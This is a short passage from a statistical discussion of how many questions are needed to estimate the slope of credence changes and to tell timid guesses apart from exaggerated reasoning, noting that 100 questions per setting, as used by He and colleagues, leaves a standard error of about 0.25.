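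This last comparison needs far more data than estimating the slope does. If the first credences have a standard deviation of 0.18 and the changes vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 400 questions are enough to put a slope of 0.11 two standard errors from zero. Distinguishing timid guesses from exaggerated reasoning with the same confidence takes about 2,100 questions, because a single true-or-false answer reveals little about whether 77% or 80% was the right credence. With 100 questions, the minimum that He and colleagues give for each of their settings, the standard error for this comparison would be about 0.25, more than twice the difference between the two explanations.
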